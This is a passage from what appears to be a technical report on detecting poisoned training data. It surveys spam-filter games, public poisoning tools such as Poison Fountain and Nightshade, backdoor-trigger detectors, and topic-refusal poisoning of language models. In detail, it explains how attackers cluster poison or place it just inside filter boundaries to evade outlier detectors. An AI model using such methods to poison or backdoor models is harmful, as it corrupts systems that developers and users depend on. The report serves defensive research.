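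A change in the data that nobody had designed to defeat the filter did much less harm. Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on the linguistics messages and tested them on a separate collection of 1,431 emails, whose legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. These filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection.

The order of moves adds to Koh and colleagues' argument mainly by separating accidental drift from deliberate evasion. Data often drift over time, and some learning methods adjust to this, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods don't allow for data that change in response to the classifier. Accidental drift may move poison into or out of the detector's blind spots. An attacker who knows the blind spots will deliberately move poison into them, which makes a miss rate close to the bound's worst case much more likely.

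The four versions of the assumption also differ in who moves last. In the same-attack version, the poison is already in place when the defender chooses the verified examples, so the defender moves last. In the other three, the detector exists before the poison does.

The anticipating filter does not need future spam to resemble past spam, but it makes other strong assumptions. Its designer has to know which changes the spammer can make and how much each would burden the spammer. The filter also depends on the spammer choosing the least burdensome changes and expecting an ordinary filter. When spammers could use synonyms, it still missed a third of the spam. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, criticise a different assumption as unrealistic, that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. If they are right, real spammers would do worse against the ordinary filter than the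 simulated ones did.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides play many rounds, with the spammer adding words and the filter learning from the altered emails. When blocking a legitimate email was very costly, the game never stabilised. Words that the spammer added in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, then returned to them once they looked harmless again. Even a detector trained on recent attacks can therefore be wrong about the next one in a predictable way.

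In the game, the attacker tries to get past a filter that was trained on untampered data, whereas a poisoner tries to corrupt the training of another model. But a poison detector is in much the same position as the spam filter, because it has to judge examples that someone may have altered to get past it. The poisoner faces an extra constraint, since the altered example must still damage the model.

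### The case for expecting repetition

The same reasoning about effort provides the best argument for the resemblance assumption. Inventing a new poisoning method takes skill and many failed attempts, while running somebody else's software may take minutes, so most attackers may prefer to copy. If they do, a detector trained on past poison will catch most future poison and force the remaining attackers to develop something new, which some may decide isn't worth the effort. Even in the game, where the spammer knew everything about the ordinary filter, that filter caught 73 of the 481 spam emails when the spammer could only use synonyms.

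The history of spam partly supports this argument. According to Dalvi and colleagues, naive Bayes filters were quite successful at first, so for a while new spam must have resembled old spam closely enough for the filters to catch it. Spammers then learned to insert harmless words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When developers adjusted the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found others. The assumption held between one trick and the next, and developers had to keep rebuilding the filters by hand. New tricks also seem to have taken little effort, which weakens an argument that relies on novel attacks being hard to produce.

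A more recent test is the movement to poison AI training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes it as a growing online effort to make AI models less useful by feeding them false or corrupted material. One of its tools, Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026. Futurism reported that the project tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect poisoned data and gives website owners links to a shared supply.

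In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities for discussion of data-poisoning and image-cloaking tools. Poison Fountain accounted for 64 of the 70 mentions of data-poisoning tools, and Nightshade and Glaze for 911 of the 953 mentions of image-cloaking tools, which alter pictures to interfere with models trained on them. This looks like strong evidence that attackers share a few tools. When a tool is public, a defender can collect labelled samples of its output without waiting for an attack.

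The counts probably exaggerate the concentration, though. One of the 25 communities is Poison Fountain's own, where its developer announces and discusses the service. Zhang and colleagues searched for tools and actions they already knew about, so homemade poison with no name would be hard to find. More than half of the 151 posts they classified as being about data poisoning apparently name no tool. People also discuss tools much more often than they report using them. Of 465 threads about nine tools, 57 contained a claim that somebody had deployed one.

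Repeated use of a tool helps the defender only if the tool's output differs from clean data in ways that a detector can learn. Zhang and colleagues found fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples, but 93.6% of the code passed a public pipeline for selecting training data, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The pipeline's rules mostly concern format and weren't trained on labelled samples of this poison, so the result doesn't rule out a supervised detector. But such a detector would have to recognise faulty reasoning in code that looks normal, which is much harder than recognising a tool's characteristic formatting.

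A shared tool can also change. Zhang and colleagues tested crawler tarpits, programs that trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. At first, 16.4% of the tarpit text survived the selection of training data, but after one trivial change of punctuation, 91.9% did. They tested fixed rules, and a trained classifier might have done better, but the result shows how little effort a new version may take. With a service like Poison Fountain, one update by the operator could change the poison on every participating website at once. Software that people download and run themselves is easier to defend against in this respect, because old versions stay in use.

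Zhang and colleagues have so far traced only small amounts of this material into training sources. They found 564 distinct documents from three tool addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers draw training text, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a finished pretraining dataset. The 564 documents outnumber the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but unlike those 250, they were not designed to teach the model a single trigger.

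It is reasonable to assume that a protest movement's future attacks will resemble its past ones as long as its tools stay the same. Its members want many people to take part, so they publish their tools, and defenders can study them. An attacker who wants to plant a secret backdoor has no reason to publish anything and can write a few hundred documents alone. Choosing a new trigger also takes almost no effort. Under the rule in Dalvi and colleagues' game, the attackers with the most to gain are the most willing to put effort into new methods, and they are probably also the ones a defender most needs to stop.

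A spam filter can miss attackers who devise their own methods and still be useful, because each spam email does only a little harm and catching the copied ones prevents most of it. A poison detector may stop nine attackers who use a public tool, but the model can still end up with a backdoor if a tenth attacker uses a different method.

The labelled examples are also biased, since they come only from attacks that somebody noticed. An attacker whose poison has never been found can repeat the same attack unchanged, and a detector trained on other attackers' poison may miss it again.

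## Do detectors recognise attacks they were not trained on?

A detector can recognise an unfamiliar attack if the attack leaves a trace that the detector has learned to detect. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that supervised detectors may do poorly on unknown attacks, but some detectors have done far better. The usual categories of attack don't predict which attacks a detector will catch. One detector caught several backdoors whose triggers were not in its training data, while another missed an attack even though its training data included the same attack on a different topic.

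### Backdoor triggers with too much fine detail

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, trained a detector for backdoored images without using any real triggers. It relies on how much fine detail an image contains. To measure this, they convert an image of N × N pixels with brightness g(x, y) into the numbers

D(j, k) = c_jk Σ_x Σ_y g(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)j/N] · cos[π(y + ½)k/N],

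where c_jk is a constant. Each number measures how strongly the image contains one pattern of waves. Small values of j and k stand for broad, gradual changes in brightness, and large values for changes from one pixel to the next. This calculation, the discrete cosine transform, is also a step in JPEG compression.

In ordinary photographs, brightness mostly changes gradually, so the high-frequency components, which represent fine detail, are small. When an attacker adds a trigger to an image, the trigger's components add to the image's. A white square adds high-frequency components because its edges are sharp, and a second photograph, faintly blended into the first, adds them by making neighbouring pixels less alike. Zeng and colleagues examined eight kinds of trigger and found unusually large high-frequency components in all of them.

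The detector learned to tell clean images from copies altered by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint copy of another image. It was then tested on triggers from published attacks, using test sets in which half of the images were poisoned. Across three image collections, it found 98.5% of the poisoned images on average. Its worst result was 90.5%, for a white square on CIFAR-10 images.

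A comparison detector was trained on the same images but worked directly on their pixels. It found only 26% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average, and none for one of the seven triggers. Training on altered examples was therefore not enough, because the detector also had to measure something those examples shared with the real triggers.

Zeng and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe their detector as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. They chose the five alterations because these follow the same general methods as known backdoor attacks. A random white rectangle closely imitates a white square, and a faint copy of another image is nearly the same as a blended trigger. Better evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar attacks comes from one in which a neural network changes a person's facial features, for example by adding a smile. The detector found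 all of these images, although none of the five alterations looks much like that change.

Moving the detector to a different collection of images hurt its performance more than the new triggers did. Half of each test set was clean, so the false positive rate f can be calculated from the detection rate d and the published accuracy. Accuracy is (d + 1 − f)/2, so f = 1 + d − 2 × accuracy. The table applies this formula to several of the tests. The "adjusted" detectors were briefly trained further on 100 clean images from the new collection and 100 altered copies of them.

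| Detector trained on | Tested on | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91–100% | 2% |
| German road signs | German road signs | 93–100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | German road signs | 96–100% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted | German road signs | 46–100% | about 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese road signs | 86–100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted | Chinese road signs | 84–100% | 25% |

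On road signs, the unadjusted detector still found nearly all of the poison, but it also flagged most of the clean images because they looked different from the clean images in the training data. If 1% of the German images were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the images it flagged would be poisoned. The adjustment removed many of the false alarms, but on German signs it also cut the detection rate for blended triggers from 96% to 46%.

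Zeng and colleagues also made smooth triggers, which lack the fine detail that the detector relies on. Poison designed to evade a detector is a separate, harder problem. When they trained the detector further on one simple smoothed pattern, it recognised that pattern with 96% accuracy but failed on other smooth triggers.

Training the detector on a smooth trigger optimised to work well as a backdoor gave a much better result. The detector recognised this trigger with 82% accuracy and found on average 89% of the images with smoothed patterns unseen in training. Using it to screen images cut the success rate of the strongest smooth trigger from 97% to between 18 and 20%.

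Their explanation is that images with the optimised trigger are harder for the detector to distinguish from clean images than images with the other smooth triggers are. A boundary tight enough to exclude the optimised trigger therefore excludes the others too.

### When labelled examples make a detector worse

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) compared detectors trained with labelled anomalies of one kind to versions trained without any labelled anomalies. When the labelled anomalies resembled normal data, the labels helped the detectors find similar anomalies but often made them much worse at finding other kinds. The labels were more helpful when the labelled anomalies looked very different from normal data.

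The study suggests that when a detector learns to separate near-normal anomalies from normal data, its scores change a great deal, and some other anomalies are affected more than others. Suppose a retailer's labelled frauds look like ordinary purchases except that they happen at night. A detector that learns to rely on the hour may give a low anomaly score to a bizarre purchase at noon, which it would have flagged without the labels.

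Both results can be right. Smooth triggers are variations on one idea, so in the detector's internal description of images they may all lie in roughly the same direction from the clean data, with the optimised trigger nearest. A boundary that excludes the nearest trigger would then exclude the rest. Anomalies of another kind may lie in a different direction, where the labelled examples don't help the detector place the boundary. This is a conjecture, since Zeng and colleagues measured how far the triggers were from clean images but not in which direction. For a defender, the pessimistic result is probably more relevant, because careful attackers make their poison look like clean data and their next method may not be a variation on the last.

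*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) gives a simple example using handwritten digits in several colours. A digit is normal if it is red or a one, and every other digit is an anomaly. The researchers trained a classifier on normal digits and only the blue anomalies, then tested it on anomalies of every colour. They measured the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher outlier score than a random normal digit, which is 50% for random guessing. The classifier reached 75%, while a detector that had no labelled anomalies from this dataset reached 98%.

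The rule "blue and not a one" separates the classifier's training examples perfectly, but it doesn't catch a green seven. If a narrow rule already fits every training label, training doesn't push the classifier to learn a more general one.

Labels help much more when the test anomalies are like the labelled ones. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, compared 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets, in 98,436 experiments. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most of the methods that could use labels beat the best method that could not. But the labelled anomalies and the test anomalies were random samples from the same datasets, so the resemblance assumption held by design. Like SAGE's results, these say little about the next attack. (A 2026 benchmark, *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, extends the comparison to 36 algorithms and 61 datasets, and also includes general-purpose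 classifiers.)

Researchers who build software to detect network break-ins have argued for decades about whether it can recognise new kinds of attack. Some systems compare traffic with descriptions of known attacks, and others learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Only the second approach is meant to catch attacks that nobody has described. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators so rarely used this approach despite extensive research. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. They suggested it was probably better suited to catching variations of known attacks.

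Their suggestion would allow a useful but limited role for supervised poison detectors. How limited depends on what counts as a variation.

### Tools that anyone can download

The image-cloaking tools Glaze and Nightshade let artists add faint protective patterns to their pictures. In this report's terminology, these pictures are poisoned, although the artists' purpose is defensive. According to the LightShed project's website, the two programs have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total.

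In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such public tools to make their own labelled examples. Their detector is a neural network trained to reproduce the added pattern but not the picture itself. If the picture is clean, there should be almost nothing to reproduce. The software then computes the entropy of the reconstructed pattern, a measure of how varied it is, and flags the image if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It detected 99.98% of images altered by Nightshade and flagged none of the clean test images.

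Detectors without labelled examples had done much worse on Nightshade. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, tested an outlier detector that looks for images with an unusual effect on training. When 1% of the training images were poisoned, the detector found less than 32% of them at a false positive rate of 10%, so at most 3% of the images it flagged would have been poisoned. The two detectors also differ in ways other than their use of labels, but the gap is so large that the labelled examples probably account for much of it.

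LightShed's 99.98% result is for a tool it was trained on. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed generalises across techniques, so one model can recognise images poisoned by several tools. This is useful, but the model may be able to do so because its training data covered all of those tools. Recognising a tool that was absent from the training data is harder.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, tested LightShed on noise outside its training data without changing the model or its threshold. They made 288 images by adding six kinds of noise to one picture, three from the protection tools and three random, and varied the strength and location of the noise. The table converts their percentages into counts.

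| Noise added to the picture | Images flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 48 |
| From Nightshade | 45 |
| Random | 37 |
| From Glaze | 24 |
| Random, enlarged twofold | 20 |
| Random, enlarged fourfold | 0 |

Enlarging random noise turns fine grain into broader, smoother blotches. LightShed flagged fine random grain more often than the noise from Glaze, and never flagged the broadest blotches. Its training therefore carried over to some unfamiliar noise, but random grain is harmless, so the 37 flagged images were false alarms. The lack of detections among the broadest blotches doesn't prove that LightShed would miss a real attack, since nobody has shown that random blotches affect a model.

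Martin and colleagues present the figures for the tools as results for protected artworks, but they had only nine artworks, and no whole number out of nine gives 50% or 93.8%. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 48, so they almost certainly come from the artificial mixtures, some of which contain only a weak trace of the tool's pattern. They also write in the accompanying text that noise from Glaze was detected in nearly all cases, which contradicts the 50% figure. These problems don't affect the contrast between fine and coarse random noise.

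Smooth alterations were also difficult for Zeng and colleagues' detector, although the two systems work differently. Both were trained on alterations that add a lot of fine structure, and they were poor at finding alterations that don't.

### The same attack on a different topic

A new attack can escape a detector without using a new method. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) studied poisoned data that teaches a language model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group of people. They tested it against two supervised detectors that look for signs of poisoning in the trained model rather than in its training data.

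One of these, PEFTGuard, is a classifier trained on many clean and poisoned adapters. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that developers train to customise a language model. Al Mamun and colleagues added adapters poisoned by their own attack to PEFTGuard's training data, then tested it on ten more that the same attack had poisoned to target different topics. It classified all ten as clean, although it recognised every adapter they tested that had been poisoned by other kinds of attack. Ten is a small sample, but a detector that caught 30% of such adapters would miss all ten less than 3% of the time.

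The other detector classifies prompts by the activity they cause inside the model. Its training data consisted of 400 harmless prompts and 400 malicious ones. Half of the malicious prompts concerned men, a topic that a poisoned model had learned to refuse, and the other half contained a trigger word. On conventional backdoors, its accuracy averaged 99.5%. This included a trigger phrase that does not appear in the description of the training data. On a model that refused questions about the Democratic Party, the figure fell to between 5 and 13%. (The study reports this as accuracy, but guessing would score 50% on its balanced test set, and the accompanying F1 scores suggest that the figures are detection rates.)

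Al Mamun and colleagues attribute the failure to the detector's lack of information about which topic the attacker has chosen. This is plausible because different trigger words may change a model's internal activity in similar ways, while a refusal about politics may look like any other refusal.

The detector for smiles worked and the detector for refusals did not, although the smiles should require a more demanding version of the resemblance assumption. Going from refusals about men to refusals about a political party requires only the same-tool version, since the attack's method stays the same and its target changes. Going from random rectangles to a neural network's smiles requires at least the known-kind version. A detector works on a new attack when that attack changes the property it measures in the same way as the old one did, and belonging to the same family is neither necessary nor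 sufficient for this.

It is hard to predict whether a detector will recognise a new attack, but a defender can find some weaknesses in advance. If there are labelled examples of five kinds of attack, the defender can train the detector on four, test it on the fifth and repeat this for each kind. Poor results would show that the detector has learned the details of particular attacks. Good results would be encouraging but not conclusive, because all five kinds are already known and a future attack may differ from them.

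### Text filters without labelled poison

Filters for language-model data have performed poorly in several recent tests. The filters had no labelled poison, so the tests measure how well a defender can do by assuming only that poison is unusual in some general way, not how well a supervised detector generalises to new attacks.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested a filter based on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a training example. The filter uses an idea from Wan and colleagues that a model learns ordinary examples sooner than poisoned ones, so examples whose loss remains high after some training are suspicious. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned, and removed the 5,000 with the highest loss. These included 48% of the poisoned examples, whereas a random half would have included about 50%. The filter therefore raised the poisoned fraction slightly,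 from 1% to 1.04%.

They suggest that the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests before the attack, so learning to refuse a few more topics was easy. The poisoned examples therefore did not have the especially high loss that the filter relied on to detect poison.

A detector can succeed without labels. According to a summary in Security Boulevard (2026), TellTale looks for poisoned examples during training and needs neither labelled poison nor a trusted clean set. It found at least 95.52% of the poison in every test, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. The tests covered several types of backdoor trigger in images, audio and text, and included Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor on which SAGE did worse than its competitors. This is better evidence of breadth than most supervised detectors have. However, the tests covered only backdoors, and poison that teaches a model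 to refuse a whole topic may behave differently during training.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied poison that makes a fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions other people contributed to its training data. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset and tried three general-purpose detectors of unusual text. They ran each detector on the instructions alone, on the responses alone and on both together. In each case, the detector flagged the most unusual 2% of the texts that remained after duplicates were removed. They also asked a language model to judge the quality of every example.

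The usual summary of such results is the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate),

where precision is the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector, and flagging 2% of this dataset at random would give about 0.02. The best result was 0.378, from a detector called CVDD working on the responses alone. It found 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poison at all. The language model found 4%, and fewer than 2% of its flags were correct, which is no better than chance.

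CVDD did much better than chance, but probably not well enough to stop the attack. Removing 39% of 100 poisoned examples leaves about 61. In a separate experiment on the same mathematics dataset, Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 poisoned examples raised the share of training questions that one model revealed almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%.

They attribute the poor results to the poison looking ordinary, since it is sensible text on the right subject with nothing harmful in it. But every poisoned example contains a request for a mathematics question and a response that supplies one, whereas an ordinary example contains a question and its solution. This may be why CVDD did best on the responses. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples could probably learn the difference and find most of the remaining poison. It would be of no obvious use against poison that teaches a model to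 refuse questions, because those responses are refusals.

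## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

An adaptive attacker knows or guesses the defence and designs the poison to get past it. Most attackers in published experiments ignore outlier scores and try either to do as much damage as possible or to hide their changes from people. A detector that does well against them may do badly against an adaptive attacker.

An early result with non-adaptive attackers was encouraging. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) studied attacks that researchers called "optimal" because the attacker searches for the poisoned examples that most increase the model's error. The only restriction was that each feature had to take a permitted value. An example far from the rest has a strong influence on a linear classifier, so this search tends to produce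 poisoned examples at the edge of the permitted range, far from genuine examples of their class.

The filter used a small set of trusted examples. It scored each training example by its distance from trusted examples of the same class, and removed it if the score exceeded that of 99% of the trusted examples. The table shows the trained classifier's error rate when the attacker added one poisoned example for every five clean ones.

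| Data and attack | No poison | Poison, no filter | Poison, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, optimal attack | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Handwritten ones and sevens, optimal attack | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Spam, random false labels | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The filter undid nearly all the damage from the optimal attack on spam. With another version, which measured the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted email, the error was 11.4% whether the attacker added 40 poisoned emails or none, so that version probably removed all 40.

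In the last row, the attacker only swapped the labels of randomly chosen genuine emails. This did slightly less damage than the optimal attack when there was no filter, but more when there was one, because a genuine email with the wrong label is still realistic and may not lie far from its new class. Paudice and colleagues concluded that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability, and that researchers should design attacks with detection in mind, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did later the same year.

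### Five ways to score an outlier

Koh and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get poison past a filter and still do serious harm. They chose five scoring rules to cover the main approaches to outlier detection. The defender fits each rule to the whole training set, including the poison. Labels are +1 or −1, and μ_y is the average of all examples labelled y.

- Distance to the class centre, s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖. This treats all directions alike.
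- Distance along the line between the centres, s(x, y) = |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)|. This ignores every direction except the one that separates the two class averages.
- Training loss. The defender first trains a model on everything, then scores each example by how badly the model fits it. For a linear support vector machine, the main model in the study, the loss is max(0, 1 − yθ·x), where θ holds the model's weights. It is zero for examples that lie on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare.
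- Distance outside the main subspace. The defender finds a small number of directions that together account for 95% of the data's total squared length. The score is the length of whatever part of x those directions leave out.
- Distance to near neighbours, which is the distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training set.

### How poison can pass them

Imagine a sheet of paper with a round cloud of red dots on the left and a cloud of blue dots on the right. An attacker adds six red dots on top of one another in an empty corner. Each has the other five at distance zero, so the neighbour rule gives it the lowest possible score. A genuine red dot at the edge of its cloud may be a centimetre from its fifth-nearest neighbour. The rule would remove the genuine dot and keep all six poisoned ones.

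Clustering also helps the attacker against two other rules. A tight group can pull the main subspace towards itself. The model is also more likely to fit a tight group than a single stray example, and once it does, the training loss on the group is low. In all three cases, the poison changes the standard the defender uses to judge it.

The two rules that use class centres are much steadier. Poison that makes up 3% of the data can't move an average far, as long as the rule removes extremely distant points. But these rules accept everything inside a nearly fixed boundary. Suppose the defender draws a circle around the red cloud just large enough to keep 95% of the red dots. The attacker can put all the poisoned dots just inside the circle, on the side where they most tilt the line between red and blue. These dots are no further from the centre than some of the genuine dots that the defender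 keeps.

The circle leaves the attacker little room in two dimensions, but much more when there are thousands of features. Suppose each class has 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two class centres are 10 units apart. Almost every genuine example then lies between 98 and 102 units from its own centre, because thousands of small deviations add up. An example placed at the exact centre of one class but labelled as the other would be only 10 units from the centre of its labelled class, so it would look unusually normal to the centre-distance rule. The rule that measures along the line between the centres is meant to catch such examples.

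But there are 9,999 other directions. A poisoned example that is one standard deviation above average in every feature lies √10,000 = 100 units from the centre, the same distance as genuine examples. If the attacker adds three copies of it for every hundred genuine examples, the class average moves by 3/103 × 100, or about 2.9 units, which is more than a quarter of the distance between the classes. No single copy is suspicious, and the only odd thing about them is that they all deviate in the same direction.

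For this reason, a more accurate description of normal data might not help much. Koh and colleagues considered replacing their simple rules with a sophisticated generative model that estimates how plausible each example is. They were sceptical because, for many natural distributions, an attacker could substantially shift the data's averages even if the model were perfect. In the example with 10,000 features, a perfect model would rate the poisoned example about as plausible as a typical genuine one.

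### Two distinct examples are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, for some common models, an attacker can cluster poisoned examples together without weakening the attack. A strong attack on these models doesn't need scattered examples that each pull the model in a slightly different way.

Their theorem concerns a defender who discards everything outside a fixed boundary and then trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression on the rest. For each class, the region inside the boundary has to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Suppose that some set of n poisoned examples would make the defender learn particular weights. Then a set of at most n poisoned examples that contains only two distinct ones, one from each class, would make the defender learn the same weights. (The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies,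 so a real attack can only approximate this.)

Training a support vector machine settles on weights at which the pulls of all the examples balance the penalty on large weights. An example with loss above zero pulls with force yx, however large the loss is, and an example with zero loss doesn't pull at all. Suppose an attacker replaces ten poisoned examples from one class, all with loss above zero, with ten copies of their average. The average lies inside the detector's boundary because the region is convex. Its loss is also above zero, because yθ·x is below 1 for each of the ten and therefore for their average. The ten copies then pull exactly as hard as the original ten examples, so the defender ends up with the same model. Logistic regression needs a longer argument, because there the strength of the pull depends on how badly the model fits the example.

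A defender who uses these models can't rely on the poison being scattered. Four of the five rules have convex regions, and clustered poison passes the neighbour rule anyway. Deleting exact duplicates would not solve the problem, because near-copies work almost as well.

The theorem assumes a fixed boundary, but in practice the defender refits it after the poison arrives. Koh and colleagues argue that refitting usually favours the attacker, because clustered poison makes its own location look more normal. With more than two classes, an attack may need more distinct examples, up to k(k − 1) for a support vector machine with k classes. For the ten handwritten digits, that is 90, far fewer than the 1,800 poisoned images that a poison fraction of 3% allows in a training set of 60,000.

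### What the attacks achieved

Koh and colleagues built three attacks on these ideas and tested them on linear support vector machines. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class. They tested each of the five rules separately against the same poison and counted an attack as successful only if it did substantial damage under all of them. The last column therefore gives the errors under whichever rule protected the model best.

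| Dataset | Clean training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, spam and legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB, positive and negative film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish, photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7, handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | almost unchanged |

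On the Enron data, 124 poisoned emails made the filter misclassify about a quarter of messages. Each percentage point of poison added about seven percentage points of error. The defender had removed about 213 emails, well over the number poisoned, so the main problem was that the rules ranked much of the poison as less suspicious than genuine mail.

Some of the five rules limited the attacks more than others. Without the centre-distance rule, an attacker could place poison arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The rule that measures along the line between the centres lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset and mattered most for the images. Without it, 1% poison raised the error on the handwritten digits to 4%. The training-loss rule lowered the error on spam by a few points. The neighbour and subspace rules did not make the attacks any less effective.

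Older attacks did much worse against the same filters. Even after Koh and colleagues had improved it in other ways, one that did not try to keep its poison's training loss low reached an error of only 10% on the Enron data under the training-loss rule. They also tried an attack that gave genuine examples false labels, and found it far weaker than their own. Paudice and colleagues had found such poison hard to filter out. The two results are compatible, because mislabelled genuine examples can be hard to detect but do limited damage. To make poison both hard to detect and damaging, the attacker has to choose the features as well as the labels.

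Regularization, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small, limits how much any single example can change the model. In these experiments, however, stronger regularization generally made the damage from poisoning worse under the centre-distance rule. The model became less able to fit the small group of poisoned examples and the clean ones at the same time, so it fitted the clean ones badly.

### How much the attacker has to know

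The two image datasets are an important exception. Even an attacker who knew everything could do little damage to the classifier that tells ones from sevens, and only limited damage to the one that tells dogs from fish. This agrees with the upper limits on damage that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had earlier calculated for these datasets. It is not yet known why some datasets resist attack. Koh and colleagues suspect that a dataset is easier to attack if it has many features and a straight boundary separates its classes less cleanly, as with film reviews.

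The results also come from linear models, for which training has a single best solution that the attacker can calculate in advance. A neural network may reach different solutions from different random starting weights, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. The poison only had to fool automatic rules. The models represented an email by its word counts, and a poisoned set of counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person reading the message could have noticed the problem.

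The attacker in these experiments also knew exactly how the defender would train the model. Koh and colleagues tested how much this mattered by varying the defender's regularization from a tenth to ten times the strength the attacker expected. At the weakest setting, one attack still produced an error of 22% on the Enron data under the centre-distance rule, while the error from another fell below 10%. They then had the defender stop training after a single pass through the data, or use a different loss function. All three attacks still worked against four of the rules, but the training-loss rule now prevented much of the damage.

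That rule may have benefited most because the training-loss score depends on the model the defender ends up with, so an attacker who mispredicts the model also mispredicts which poisoned examples will have a low loss. The centre-distance score depends only on where examples lie, and an attacker with a fair sample of the data can estimate it without knowing anything about the model. A defender can therefore gain something by keeping training details secret, though probably not for long. Koh and colleagues expect that an attacker could compensate by choosing poison with an even lower predicted loss, to leave a margin for error.

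A trusted clean set, like the one Paudice and colleagues used, should help against clustered poison. If the defender measures distances only to trusted examples, six poisoned dots in a corner no longer look normal just because they are close to one another. A trusted set helps much less against poison just inside a fixed boundary, because 3% poison hardly moved the class centres. Koh and colleagues did not test a filter with trusted data, but their attacks on the spam data did nearly as much damage when they fixed the boundary in advance using only clean data as when they kept adjusting for the poison's effect on it.

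### Neural networks and poison that blends in

Attackers can also poison neural networks with data that doesn't stand out, even when they haven't designed it to evade a particular filter. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced Gradient Matching, one of the attacks on which Han and colleagues later tested SAGE. The attacker slightly changes correctly labelled images so that together they pull the network's weights in nearly the same direction as a falsely labelled copy of the target image would. As with the two-point theorem, the attack relies on the combined effect, so no single image has to look wrong. Altering 0.1% of the training images by less than 8 brightness levels per pixel was enough to make a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, misclassify the target.

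Geiping and colleagues found that existing defences gave little protection. Only strong differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can change the model, partly reduced the attack's effects.

One filter, EPIC, did worse than chance at finding this kind of poison. In Han and colleagues' experiments, it caught about 12% of the poisoned images, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 40%. The poisoned images were apparently less isolated in their effect on training than ordinary photographs, much as Koh and colleagues' clusters were less isolated than genuine emails. Deep k-NN and Meta-Sift did better than chance, but each missed at least 88% of the poison.

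Backdoors leave a more obvious trace, in principle. A network that has learned to respond to a trigger often represents poisoned images differently from clean ones, and many detectors look for a separate group in these internal features. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues questioned whether such a group has to exist. Their attack Adap-Blend makes the poison harder to separate, partly by including cover samples, images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Because the trigger alone no longer predicts the attacker's target class, training puts less pressure on the network to represent all triggered images alike.

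Yang and colleagues included this attack when they compared SCR with eight other detectors. The table shows detection rates for it and for Blended, an older attack that also mixes a faint pattern into images but isn't designed to evade such detectors. In each case, the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images.

| Detector | Blended, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | Blended, CIFAR-100 | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-100 |
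|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 92% | 90% | 26% | 10% |
| SCAn | 96% | wrong class | 100% | wrong class |
| Beatrix | 96% | 41% | 77% | 14% |
| FLARE | 98% | 1% | 92% | 0% |
| AGPD | 98% | 97% | 99% | 94% |
| Confusion Training | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 83% | 20% | 17% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 73% | 64% | 85% | 79% |
| SCR | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

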